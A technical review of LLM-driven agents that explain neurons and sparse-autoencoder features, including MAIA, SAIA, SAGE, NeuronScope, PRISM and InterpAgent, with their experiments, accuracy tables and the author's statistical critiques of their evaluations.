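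To test descriptions against known answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector. Some responded to one concept (such as stripes), some to either of two (such as trains or instruments), and some to one concept only when another was present (such as a dog with a leash). Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description closer to the label. They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time, the specialists to MILAN 83%, and MAIA to the specialists 53%, which is nearly even. These neurons are easier to describe than real ones because the detector can recognize only fairly simple concepts.

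One experiment comes close to isolating the value of the loop. The researchers trained an image classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background, and then tested it with the backgrounds switched. They picked 50 informative neurons and asked MAIA which ones responded to a breed regardless of background. MAIA chose 22, and a simple classifier that used only those neurons was right 84% of the time, up from 73% for the original. In a comparison without experiments, GPT-4V, the model that drives MAIA, captioned each neuron's top images, and the researchers kept the neurons with captions about dogs. That gave 69% accuracy, about the same as 22 neurons chosen at random. Selecting neurons by MILAN's captions gave 79%. The comparison favored MAIA, though, because only MAIA was asked directly about backgrounds.

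### Where MAIA went wrong

MAIA sometimes settled on an explanation too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the top photographs, then wrote an overly specific description based on that one picture without testing further. Its instructions may have contributed, because they told it to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments. But a low activation on a picture that should have produced a high one refutes a hypothesis.

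MAIA's image tools also made mistakes. The generator might draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one, and the editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. The researchers therefore told MAIA to request replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals.

### A description that has to pass its own test

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that looks for details an image classifier relies on when it recognizes something. SAIA adds a step that MAIA lacked. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate LLM uses that conclusion to write 20 image prompts, ten for images that should score high with the classifier and ten for images that should score low. If the actual scores of the two groups aren't far enough apart, SAIA gets the results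 and starts a new round of experiments.

For example, SAIA first concluded that a classifier recognized teddy bears best in educational settings. The new pictures didn't support this. The highest-scoring ones showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA made that its next hypothesis. It can run ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers with a built-in preference, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better with each round, and better than those of MILAN or a MAIA-style agent. The researchers measured this with almost the same test that SAIA uses to check itself, so some improvement is unsurprising. But SAIA still did better when they ran ten MAIA-style agents per classifier and kept the description that did best on that measure. SAIA's lead was modest when GPT-4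 compared descriptions with the true preference. GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over each rival's about 60% of the time where the built-in preference was strong.

Ten more classifiers each relied on two attributes. When a classifier required both at once, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, while the MAIA-style agent found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one case out of five.

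SAIA's self-check handles the second kind, the polysemantic case, badly. Suppose the agent has found the preference for "wooden" but missed the one for "on a beach". Its pictures of wooden benches will score high, and its pictures of metal benches will mostly score low because few of them are on a beach, so the description passes and the agent stops. Li and colleagues suggest making the agent search explicitly for further preferences.

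A full ten-round run costs about $3, so a million components would cost about $3 million, compared with roughly $200 for Paulo and colleagues' single-pass labels. Most runs stop early and prices have changed, but adjusting for both could not plausibly close the gap.

OpenMAIA, another 2025 successor, replaced MAIA's proprietary models with open ones. The MAIA researchers had earlier tried an open model, LLaVA-Next, but it tended to describe the pictures instead of revising its hypotheses, and much of its code didn't run. They also tried Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was free but not open, and it once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture that had never been generated. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent with vision-language models small enough to run locally. The agent's shortened instructions are to request one to three images or edits at a time and to conclude after 25 rounds.

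### From pictures to prompts

Most of MAIA's method carries over to language models. The top-activating photographs become top-activating texts, the darkened regions become activations on individual tokens, and an edited picture becomes a matched pair of prompts. Text also removes one source of error, because the target model receives exactly the words the agent wrote, with no image generator in between. However, leaving something out is harder in text than in a picture, because the sentence "he wore no tie" still contains the word "tie". An agent that wants a text without ties has to write about something else.

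Changing only one thing is also harder in text than in an image. A good image editor can add a bow tie without changing the face. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" changes the profession, but also the spelling, how common the word is, the gender many readers would assume and perhaps the number of tokens. Any of these could explain a drop in activation. The agent therefore needs several replacements that differ in different ways, such as "surgeon", "plumber" and "priest", to tell which property the component responds to.

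## SAGE: several explanations tested in parallel

One of MAIA's mistakes was to settle on an explanation too early. SAGE, which Han and colleagues released in November 2025, starts with several explanations of an SAE feature, tests each in its own series of experiments, and keeps every explanation that survives its tests. It can therefore describe a polysemantic feature in several parts instead of one vague phrase. Han and colleagues presented SAGE in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. A February 2026 revision of the paper has the same results as the original.

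### How SAGE investigates a feature

GPT-5 does all the reasoning, with different prompts for proposing explanations, designing tests, analyzing activations and reviewing the evidence. SAGE takes each feature through these steps:

1. It collects the ten texts with the highest activations from the feature's Neuronpedia page.
2. GPT-5 describes the patterns in those texts and writes four hypotheses.
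3. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a test text that should activate the feature strongly if the hypothesis is right.
4. Software runs the texts through the target model and the SAE, and records the activations.
5. GPT-5 compares each activation with the prediction and chooses one of the four outcomes below.
6. SAGE repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or has run out of turns. GPT-5 then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final description.

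In step 2, SAGE prompts GPT-5 to make narrow claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words". The prompt also requires at least one hypothesis about what will leave the feature inactive, so at most three of the four are rival explanations of what activates it.

| Outcome | When GPT-5 chooses it | What SAGE does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The activation is strong, as predicted | Keeps the hypothesis for the final description |
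| Reject | Repeated tests fail or contradict the hypothesis | Drops the hypothesis |
| Refine | The activation partly matches the prediction | Rewrites the hypothesis and the test text |
| Refute | The activation contradicts the prediction | Keeps the hypothesis and writes a different test text |

"Refute" is an odd name for an outcome that the hypothesis survives. An unexpected zero may be the fault of the text, so SAGE tries another text before rejecting the hypothesis. But each retry also gives a wrong hypothesis another chance to pass. If one in ten texts written for a wrong hypothesis activates the feature anyway, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

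Han and colleagues write the step from one turn to the next as

(Hᵢ(t+1), Tᵢ(t+1), statusᵢ) = Transition(Hᵢ(t), Tᵢ(t), aᵢ(t))

where Hᵢ(t) is hypothesis i at turn t, Tᵢ(t) is the text written to test it, and aᵢ(t) is the activation that the text produced. Despite the notation, Transition is a prompt and not a formula. GPT-5 reads the activations and picks the outcome, and the rule sets no level that an activation must reach before a hypothesis passes.

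Every test goes into a growing record of evidence:

E(t) = E(t−1) ∪ {(Hᵢ(t), Tᵢ(t), aᵢ(t)) for i = 1, …, n}

With four hypotheses still open, three turns add twelve entries to the record. GPT-5 uses this record when it writes later tests. This is the main protection against a hypothesis that succeeds by luck on its third try, because the record still includes the two earlier failures.

Before the final description, GPT-5 reviews all the hypotheses, including the rejected ones. It is instructed to check that each has had at least two or three tests, look for gaps and contradictions, and request more tests if necessary. SAGE allows three such reviews and then writes its conclusion regardless. The extra tests are supposed to be simple sentences of three to ten words, such as "She left for Paris" as a negative control. Such short sentences are easy to interpret but can't reveal much about a feature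 that depends on a long context.

### "Can't", and a lock on a door

Neuronpedia's label for one feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and the activation was zero both times. SAGE's final description covers only the apostrophe and "t" in "can't".

"Won't" and "don't" are good boundary prompts because they have the same ending and grammatical function as "can't", so the broader label clearly predicts that they will activate the feature. Suppose, as in the bank example, that even a correct hypothesis gives a wrong prediction 10% of the time. Two zeros then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the broad label and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the narrow one. If the two labels started with even odds, the odds are now 81 to 1 in favor of the narrow one.

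The two tests don't show whether the feature responds to the spelling of "can't" or to its meaning. Testing a sentence with "cannot" would help, since "cannot" has the same meaning but no apostrophe.

The other feature, from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B, concerns locks in computer programs, which stop threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from changing the same data at once. Neuronpedia's label was "mentions of multithreading synchronization and thread-safety mechanisms, especially lock-related constructs and events". SAGE confirmed that locking code in Python, C++ and Java activated the feature. It then tested "He turned the lock on the door", and the activation stayed at its baseline. The final description lists the code constructs and adds that everyday uses of "lock" and "unlock", and the name "Sherlock", do not activate the feature.

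Han and colleagues present this as an improvement on a vague label. It is more explicit, but the door sentence counts against the hypothesis that the feature responds to the word "lock" anywhere, which neither method proposed as its final answer. Neuronpedia's label already restricted the feature to multithreading, so the door sentence is consistent with that label.

The two labels give different predictions for some texts, such as "Both threads were waiting for the same lock", an ordinary prose sentence about multithreading. Neuronpedia's label covers "mentions" of synchronization, so it predicts that the feature will be active. SAGE's description covers code and excludes natural-language uses, so, read literally, it predicts that the feature will be inactive. The door sentence doesn't show which label is more accurate because it changes both the topic, from programming to doors, and the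 form, from code to prose.

### When every hypothesis passes

A deeper problem is that SAGE writes each text for one hypothesis and judges that hypothesis by the result. Take the invented bank feature again, which responds to "bank" only in financial text. SAGE might run these tests:

| Hypothesis | Text written for it | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | "She went to the bank to pay in a cheque" | active | accept |
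| Financial topics | "The bank raised its mortgage rates" | active | accept |
| "Bank" in financial text | "Her bank refused the loan" | active | accept |

SAGE accepts all three, although only the last is right. The measurements are correct, but an LLM asked to use the word "bank" will usually write about money, and it will often mention a bank when asked to write about money. The sentence "The otter slept on the river bank" would show that the word hypothesis is wrong, but SAGE tests it only if GPT-5 happens to generate it.

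GPT-5 often does write such texts, as "won't" and the door lock show. The final review gives it another chance to do so, because the prompt includes a question about contradictions between hypotheses. Still, the transition rule never requires a text for which two hypotheses make different predictions. Adding that requirement would take little extra compute. If GPT-5 recorded what every open hypothesis predicted for every text, each activation would test up to four hypotheses instead of one, with no extra runs of the target model. Texts with conflicting predictions would also be easy to spot.

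Overlap matters most for polysemantic features. According to Han and colleagues, SAGE discovers a polysemantic feature when it accepts several explanations that do not overlap. Accepting several overlapping explanations, as in the table, is not evidence of polysemanticity. GPT-5 has to distinguish the two cases when it writes the final description.

One of the published examples looks like a real success, because a label with one meaning could hardly have covered the feature's behavior. SAGE found that a feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4B responds to "amnesty" (but not "Amnesty International"), "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The last three share the letters "mst", but according to SAGE's description those letters are not enough, because "Amsterdam" and "hamster" also contain them and do not activate the feature.

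In other examples, the extra part of the description is a side effect of one pattern rather than a second meaning. A feature for "terrestrial" also activates weakly on "aquatic", but only when both words are in the same list. A feature for "sudden" and "suddenly" spills over onto the comma and the "was" in "Suddenly, there was". These details are useful, and a single-pass label would probably omit them, but a count of accepted hypotheses would exaggerate how polysemantic SAE features are.

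### SAGE against Neuronpedia's single pass

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on three target models. They chose four layers in each model and drew ten features at random from each layer, 120 in all. Both methods used GPT-5 to write explanations and started from Neuronpedia's top texts. The features in Qwen3-4B came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP layer.

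SAGE uses two scores, generative accuracy and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a new text counts as a success if its activation is more than half the highest activation among the ten starting texts. Predictive accuracy is a correlation, based on OpenAI's simulation score. It uses texts that SAGE has not used before, drawn from high, medium and low activation groups. For each token, the LLM gives a probability to each activation level from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. If the LLM gives 50% to level 6 and 50% to level 8, the prediction is 7.

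| Target model | Layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
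| | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| **Average** | | **0.30** | **0.59** | **0.64** | **0.71** |

SAGE had the higher generative accuracy in all twelve settings. It had the higher predictive accuracy in eleven and tied in the other.

Han and colleagues report generative gains of 29% to 458%. The 458% is the rise from 0.12 to 0.67 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B. That gain is also large in absolute terms, but percentages are a poor guide when the starting score is close to zero. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the score more than tripled but reached only 0.28.

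The paper also reports that the gains are largest in deeper layers, but its figures show little trend. Averaged over the three models, the absolute gains are 0.29 in layer 3, 0.33 in layer 7, 0.18 in layer 11 and 0.34 in layer 23. Without GPT-OSS-20B, the gain is smaller in layer 23 (0.24) than in layer 3 (0.27). The clearer pattern is that both methods do worse in layers 11 and 23.

Han and colleagues tested only ten features per setting, which they list as a limitation, and they give no error bars. A rough estimate is possible from *SAEExplainer*, which uses the same kind of generative accuracy on 300 features per layer and reports 95% intervals of about ±0.04 for the difference between two methods. If SAGE's features vary to a similar degree, an interval for ten features would be √30, or about 5.5, times as wide, which is roughly ±0.22. Half of the twelve generative gains are no bigger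 than that, so the figures for single layers are unreliable. For all 120 features together, the interval shrinks to about ±0.06, so the average gain of 0.28 is very unlikely to be luck.

### Where the gain comes from

SAGE's bigger improvement is on generative accuracy, the score that most resembles its own loop. In every turn, GPT-5 writes a text to fit a hypothesis and checks whether it activates the feature. Generative accuracy repeats this step with the final description. SAGE's explanations have therefore already been revised using this kind of test, unlike the single-pass label.

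The final texts are new, so an explanation that lets an LLM write texts that activate the feature has captured something about it. But generative accuracy can't detect a label that is too narrow, and a loop that keeps whatever activates the feature most strongly might drift towards such labels.

*SAEExplainer*, which shares a senior author with SAGE, provides some evidence of this drift. It trains a model to prefer, out of several candidate labels for a feature, the one that leads to the highest activation. As the number of candidates rose from two to six to ten, generative accuracy increased at each step, but the labels became steadily worse at identifying text that the target model produced when researchers amplified the feature. *SAEExplainer* attributes this to narrower labels.

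SAGE's predictive accuracy is somewhat reassuring. The measure includes texts with medium and low activations, so a description that was far too narrow should score lower, but SAGE's descriptions gained 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for GPT-OSS-20B but only 0.02 for Qwen3-4B. The predictive gain of 0.07 is in correlation and the generative gain of 0.28 is in success rate, so they aren't directly comparable, but one would expect this contrast if practice explained part of the generative gain.

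Neither score focuses on near misses. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used SAGE as a baseline for DAFI. In its tests of SAGE, 84.6% of the texts that should have activated a feature did so, but only 72.8% of the boundary prompts left it inactive.

SAGE's descriptions are also longer. In the four pairs that Han and colleagues print, Neuronpedia's labels have 12 to 14 words and SAGE's have 15 to 28. The extra words often help raise the scores. SAGE's descriptions quote the strings that activate a feature, which an LLM can copy into new texts. They also rank the strings by strength, which is very useful to an LLM that has to predict activations on a scale from 0 to 10. The description for "terrestrial" marks the whole word as strong and some fragments of it as moderate, and another feature's description ranks "UM" above "um" and "AM".

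Some of this detail could come from experiments and some from the instructions. The ten starting texts already include activations for individual tokens, so a single request to GPT-5 for exact strings and relative strengths might produce some of the same detail. A fair comparison would use the same instructions and length for SAGE and the single request.

Using GPT-5 for both methods removes one large confound. In *SAEExplainer*, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write single-pass labels raised generative accuracy by 18 to 22 percentage points, without any experiments, in both tested layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though it made little difference for Gemma-2-27B. If SAGE had been compared with Neuronpedia's default labels, much of its advantage could have come from the stronger model.

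In layers 11 and 23 of Qwen3-4B, roughly three quarters of the texts written from SAGE's final descriptions failed, even though the loop had tested those descriptions with texts of the same kind. This may be because the standards differ. GPT-5 can accept a hypothesis after any activation it considers strong, whereas a text must reach half of the maximum activation to pass in the final scoring. For example, SAGE's description of the "can't" feature, which is from layer 23, includes the phrase "moderate activations". Texts with "can't" may often fall short of half the maximum, so a correct description would still score badly. Some of these features may also be unreliable in the way that Tian and colleagues found.

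### How many hypotheses?

Han and colleagues varied only one design choice, the number of starting hypotheses. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Going from ten to fifteen raised token use from 26,500 to 31,500 per turn, so they made ten the default.

However, they give the number as four when describing the main experiment, and their published prompt has spaces for four. It is unclear which number they used for the results in the table. The difference probably matters little, since increasing the number from five to fifteen changed predictive accuracy by only 0.019.

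That small effect is a reason to doubt that SAGE's advantage comes from parallel hypotheses. Five hypotheses may already be enough for most features, or the experiments may account for most of the advantage regardless of the number of hypotheses. Han and colleagues report no run with a single starting hypothesis and the same number of tests, which would measure the value of having rivals. They also report no run in which GPT-5 wrote several hypotheses and combined them without testing any, which would measure the value of the experiments.

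## Multi-Shot AutoInterp and NeuronScope: features that resist a single label

Some components get poor labels even from a strong LLM. The top texts may not reveal the pattern, the component may have several patterns that no single phrase covers, or there may be no pattern to describe. Multi-Shot AutoInterp (MSA) runs experiments on SAE features that are hard to explain in one attempt. NeuronScope breaks the description of a polysemantic neuron into parts and revises each part separately.

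### A feature that looked opaque

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, criticizes earlier studies because the people or LLMs that failed to explain a feature had typically had only one attempt and no way to run experiments. A multi-shot AutoInterp (MSA) agent forms hypotheses, tests them with targeted experiments on new texts, reads the feature's activations and refines its explanation.

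The paper's main example is a feature that had looked opaque to the researchers. According to the agent, it activates on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism, in which two ideas play matching roles. Two invented examples of such parallelism are "The lawyer reads contracts and the doctor reads scans" and "Rust ruins iron; envy ruins friendships". These sentences share no topic and almost no words, so an LLM that looks for a common word or subject will find little.

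Experiments can better test whether a feature responds to parallel ideas. "The lawyer reads contracts and the office closes at six" keeps half of the original sentence but breaks the parallel. "Lawyers read contracts all day; for a doctor it is scans" keeps the parallel ideas but drops the repeated grammar. A feature for parallel ideas should respond to the second of these test sentences but not the first.

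On difficult features, MSA predicted activations with "7.7% greater prediction accuracy" than current methods. From a baseline of 60%, for example, accuracy would rise to 67.7% if the figure means percentage points, or to 64.6% if it means a relative increase.

The choice of difficult features matters more than this ambiguity. If researchers pick features because their single-pass labels scored badly, some of those scores were low by chance and will rise on new texts even if the labels stay the same. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating texts, the reliability of detection scores on Pythia-160M was only 0.18. With that reliability, features chosen for scoring 10 points below average would score only about 1.8 points below it the next time, a rise of 8.2 points with no new labels. A gain of 7.7% is therefore convincing only if the old and new labels are both scored on the same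 new texts.

### Hard to explain, or nothing to explain

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that features previously thought uninterpretable may be "simply not amenable to single-shot explanation", and that people could therefore understand more of a model than earlier studies suggested. The parallelism feature is a good example, but it is only one feature, and an average gain is weak evidence about the others. If 22 features out of 100 rose from 60% to 95% accuracy and the other 78 didn't change, the average would rise by 7.7 points, but most of the difficult features would still be unexplained.

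Alternatively, some features may have no compact meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) introduces a test that can help check this because it doesn't need a label. A person or an LLM sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small model, the researchers themselves averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

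If a feature has a high intruder score but a poor label, the label is probably at fault, and an agent could find a better one. A low intruder score is harder to interpret because the test also relies on a single look at a few texts, so the parallelism feature might have failed it too.

A better experiment would start with features that score near 20%, let an agent investigate them, and then repeat the intruder test with the agent's explanation shown. If accuracy rose to 70% on texts the agent had never seen, the features had a pattern that a single look had missed. If accuracy stayed near 20% after many rounds of investigation, that would suggest these features have no compact meaning, although a better agent might still find one.

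The experiment needs two controls. One is to run the same agent on random directions in the target model, because annotators in the BERT study found convincing patterns in those as well. The other is to limit the length of the explanation, because an agent can become more accurate by listing more strings without ever finding a short description that predicts the rest. If a feature responds to 40 unrelated strings, listing ten covers a quarter of its behavior and listing 20 covers half. *automating interpretability with agents* gives weak evidence that feature quality limits scores.

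Kim and colleagues classify failures in a similar way. An explanation can miss a shared surface pattern, such as a common suffix, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. More experiments could fix either mistake. Other failures come from the SAE. A feature may activate on a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern, or two features may split one concept between them, for example by each responding to an arbitrary set of mathematical terms.

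Neither side of the argument accounts for that last failure. "Mathematical terms" is a compact meaning, but it describes the two features together. An agent that studies only one of them will keep finding exceptions it can't explain. If it measured both, it could find that one or the other activates on nearly every mathematical term.

Some features also have little to do with what a text is about. Several studies had found SAE features that activate on more than 10%, or even 50%, of all tokens, and it was unclear whether these were real or a by-product of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they are real, and its categories include features that track a token's position. Someone looking for a shared topic in the texts that activate such a feature would find none, even though its meaning can be stated briefly as "position in the text". An agent could discover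 this by moving one word to different places in a text, if it considers position as a hypothesis.

### Competing and complementary hypotheses

Competing hypotheses explain the same activations differently, and at most one of them is right. For example, "the word bank" and "financial text" are competing explanations of why a feature responded to a sentence about mortgages at the bank. Complementary hypotheses each explain some of a component's activations, and all of them can be right. "Recipes" and "court rulings" are complementary for a neuron that responds to both.

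An agent has to give competing hypotheses probabilities that sum to 1, because evidence for one counts against the others. It has to estimate the probability of each complementary hypothesis separately, because a feature's strong response to a recipe isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis that it responds to court rulings.

The agent usually doesn't know in advance which case it has. It can find out by writing one prompt that fits only hypothesis A and another that fits only hypothesis B:

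| Prompt that fits only A | Prompt that fits only B | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | A is right and B is wrong |
| inactive | active | B is right and A is wrong |
| active | active | A and B are complementary, or both belong to one broader pattern |
| inactive | inactive | The component needs both A and B, or neither hypothesis is right |

If "dogs" and "cats" both pass, as in the third row, the agent should try a hamster example before it calls the component polysemantic, since "pets" would explain both results. Some agents, such as InterpAgent, flag components that may be polysemantic.

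Scoring has to change too. Suppose six of a neuron's ten activating texts are recipes, four are court rulings, and no other kind of text activates it. With a perfect judge, the label "recipes" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75, while "court rulings" has an F1 of 0.57. A loop that treats the two labels as rivals keeps "recipes" and discards "court rulings", even though the second label correctly describes 40% of the activating texts. The combined label "recipes or court rulings" would have an F1 of 1.

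### How NeuronScope splits a neuron

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, address the complementary case. Their system assumes that a neuron's activating texts are a mixture of several groups, and it tries to write one precise description for each. It works in five steps:

1. It collects the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, from web pages and chatbot conversations.
2. GPT-4o writes broad explanations that keep every plausible cue.
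3. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, each a sentence that begins with words such as "This neuron activates when".
4. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups similar sentences, and the system keeps the sentence nearest the center of each group.
5. GPT-4o revises each of these sentences for up to five rounds. It sees the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones per round, and the system keeps the version with the highest score.

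The score in step 5 is OpenAI's simulation score on held-out texts, with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator.

No agent writes new test prompts. NeuronScope looks for better wording using only the texts it already has, so it can't tell apart two descriptions that fit those texts equally well. Step 4 groups sentences about the neuron, although its aim is to divide up the activating texts.

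The consequences are visible in the examples. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, an older single-label method from the research lab Transluce listed Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, and described them as US cities that often appear near a university or another institution. NeuronScope gives three descriptions:

- the token "Rolla" in any text
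- towns linked to notable institutions, events or characteristics
- any town or city in the world

These descriptions are nested, so they compete at least in part. If the neuron responded to every town in the world, the other two descriptions would be unnecessary. All eight towns on the older list have universities, so "American college towns" might cover them all. Testing the neuron on "The bus stopped in Swindon" and "She rented a flat in Pullman" would quickly narrow this down, but NeuronScope has no step for running such tests.

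Clustering can also lose a meaning. For another neuron in the same layer, one of three raw explanations was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and step 3 turned it into two sentences. The six final descriptions cover comment symbols, plus signs, and faulty or unfinished code, with a good deal of overlap, but none mentions calculation. HDBSCAN leaves out sentences that have too few close neighbors, which may be why this meaning was lost.

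### What the refinement gained

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models, with 200 neurons per layer. They chose the neurons that activated most often, so the number of meanings per neuron may not be typical. The table averages their results over the layers.

| Target model | Meanings per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
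| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The score rose in all twelve layers, by 0.05 to 0.10. The baseline is NeuronScope without step 5, so these numbers measure how much refinement adds after the splitting. They don't show that several descriptions work better than one. The comparison with Transluce's method consists of printed descriptions for five neurons, without scores.

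Part of the gain may come from selection. The winner is chosen from 40 candidates, eight in each of five rounds, and the paper describes no separate set of texts for scoring it. If all 40 were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best score would be 2.16 standard deviations too high on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 would then produce the whole gain. The real inflation should be smaller, because the candidates are scored on the same texts and some of the noise is therefore shared.

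Liu and colleagues also tracked 20 Llama neurons and found that scores rose early and leveled off after about five rounds, which they read as convergence. Pure noise would give a similar curve, with the best score 1.42 standard deviations too high after one round, 1.77 after two and 2.16 after five.

At least one description seems to fit the texts it was based on too closely. The older method associated one neuron with sequences and combinations, but the neuron's final description is about the word "combo" when it refers to pairing "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game. Scoring the finished descriptions on new texts would show how common this problem is.

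PRISM, a single-pass method, allows a more direct comparison between several descriptions and one. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues sort 1,000 texts that strongly activate a feature into five clusters and have an LLM describe each cluster. To score a description, an LLM writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a written text activates the feature more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance.

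| Components | Best single-label method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2 SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, but it gives PRISM five attempts and each rival only one. The average is more informative because, like generative accuracy, this test doesn't penalize a description for covering only one meaning, so five correct descriptions would have a high average. PRISM's average on Llama neurons is barely above chance, which suggests that many of its descriptions were wrong or too vague to be useful.

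PRISM writes five descriptions for each feature. On the Gemma-2 features, Neuronpedia's single label scored higher than even the best of the five, though the confidence intervals overlap. PRISM's descriptions were more alike for these features than for any other group tested, as one would expect if most of these features have one meaning. When Kopf and colleagues increased the number of clusters, the best description improved but the average got worse.

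## InterpAgent: ranking rival hypotheses on seven measures

A system that writes several descriptions of one component needs a way to choose among them. NeuronScope uses a single simulation score, and SAGE has GPT-5 decide. InterpAgent scores each hypothesis on seven measures and selects the one with the best average rank. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tested it mostly on SAE features from Google's Gemma-2 models and found that revised hypotheses usually outranked single-pass labels. But their count gives the revisions four chances to win and the single-pass label only one, which alone could account for most of the result.

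### The loop

InterpAgent has a supervisor and two specialized agents. FeatureFinder looks for features related to a subject, and FeatureExplainer explains a given feature in these steps:

1. It starts with one or more seed hypotheses. They can come from a user, from an existing label or from an LLM that has read the top-activating texts.
2. For each hypothesis, an LLM writes 12 texts that should activate the feature (the predicted positives) and 12 matched negative controls.
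3. Software runs the texts through the target model and records the activations.
4. FeatureExplainer scores the hypothesis on seven measures and ranks it against the others.
5. The LLM looks at the weakest measures and writes a revision aimed at them. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that the hypothesis is too broad. The revision also has to differ from earlier attempts in meaning and structure.

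The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, such as five. It can stop earlier if the same hypothesis ranks first in consecutive rounds, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new negative controls expose no further false positives.

Sometimes two hypotheses with different meanings both score well at the end. If each does better than the other on at least one measure, InterpAgent flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both.

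With the negative controls, every hypothesis has to predict inactivity as well as activity, which SAGE did not require. But each text still tests only one hypothesis, as in SAGE, even when the controls are matched. To test the word hypothesis about the invented bank feature, for example, an LLM might write "She paid the cheque in at the bank" and the control "She paid the cheque in at the office". The hypothesis would pass this test perfectly even though it is wrong.

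### The seven measures

| Measure | How InterpAgent computes it |
|---|---|
| Detection | F1 of a judge model that sorts ten texts, five of which activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Share of activating texts in which a judge accepts one or two randomly highlighted tokens as the cause |
| Surprisal | Difference between a judge's ratings of how well active and inactive texts fit the hypothesis |
| Embedding | Difference between active and inactive texts in their similarity to the hypothesis, according to an embedding model |
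| Judge | One rating from 0 to 10 of how well the hypothesis fits the top texts, divided by 10 |
| p-value | Result of a t-test of whether predicted positives have higher activations than the controls |
| Cohen's d | Size of that difference in activations |

InterpAgent rescales the surprisal and embedding measures so that 0.5 means no difference between active and inactive texts.

Only the p-value and Cohen's d compare measured activations directly. An LLM's opinion enters into four of the other five, so InterpAgent only partly escapes the self-referential loop that Kim and colleagues describe. Cohen's d is

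d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / s, where s = √[((n₊ − 1)s₊² + (n₋ − 1)s₋²) / (n₊ + n₋ − 2)]

Here ā₊ and ā₋ are the average activations on the predicted positives and the controls, s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts. If the positives average 6, the controls average 2 and the pooled standard deviation s is 2, then d = 2. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large.

The p-value adds little to Cohen's d. With n texts in each group, the t-statistic used to compute it equals d × √(n/2), so the two measures rank hypotheses in almost the same order, and the same comparison counts as two of the seven votes.

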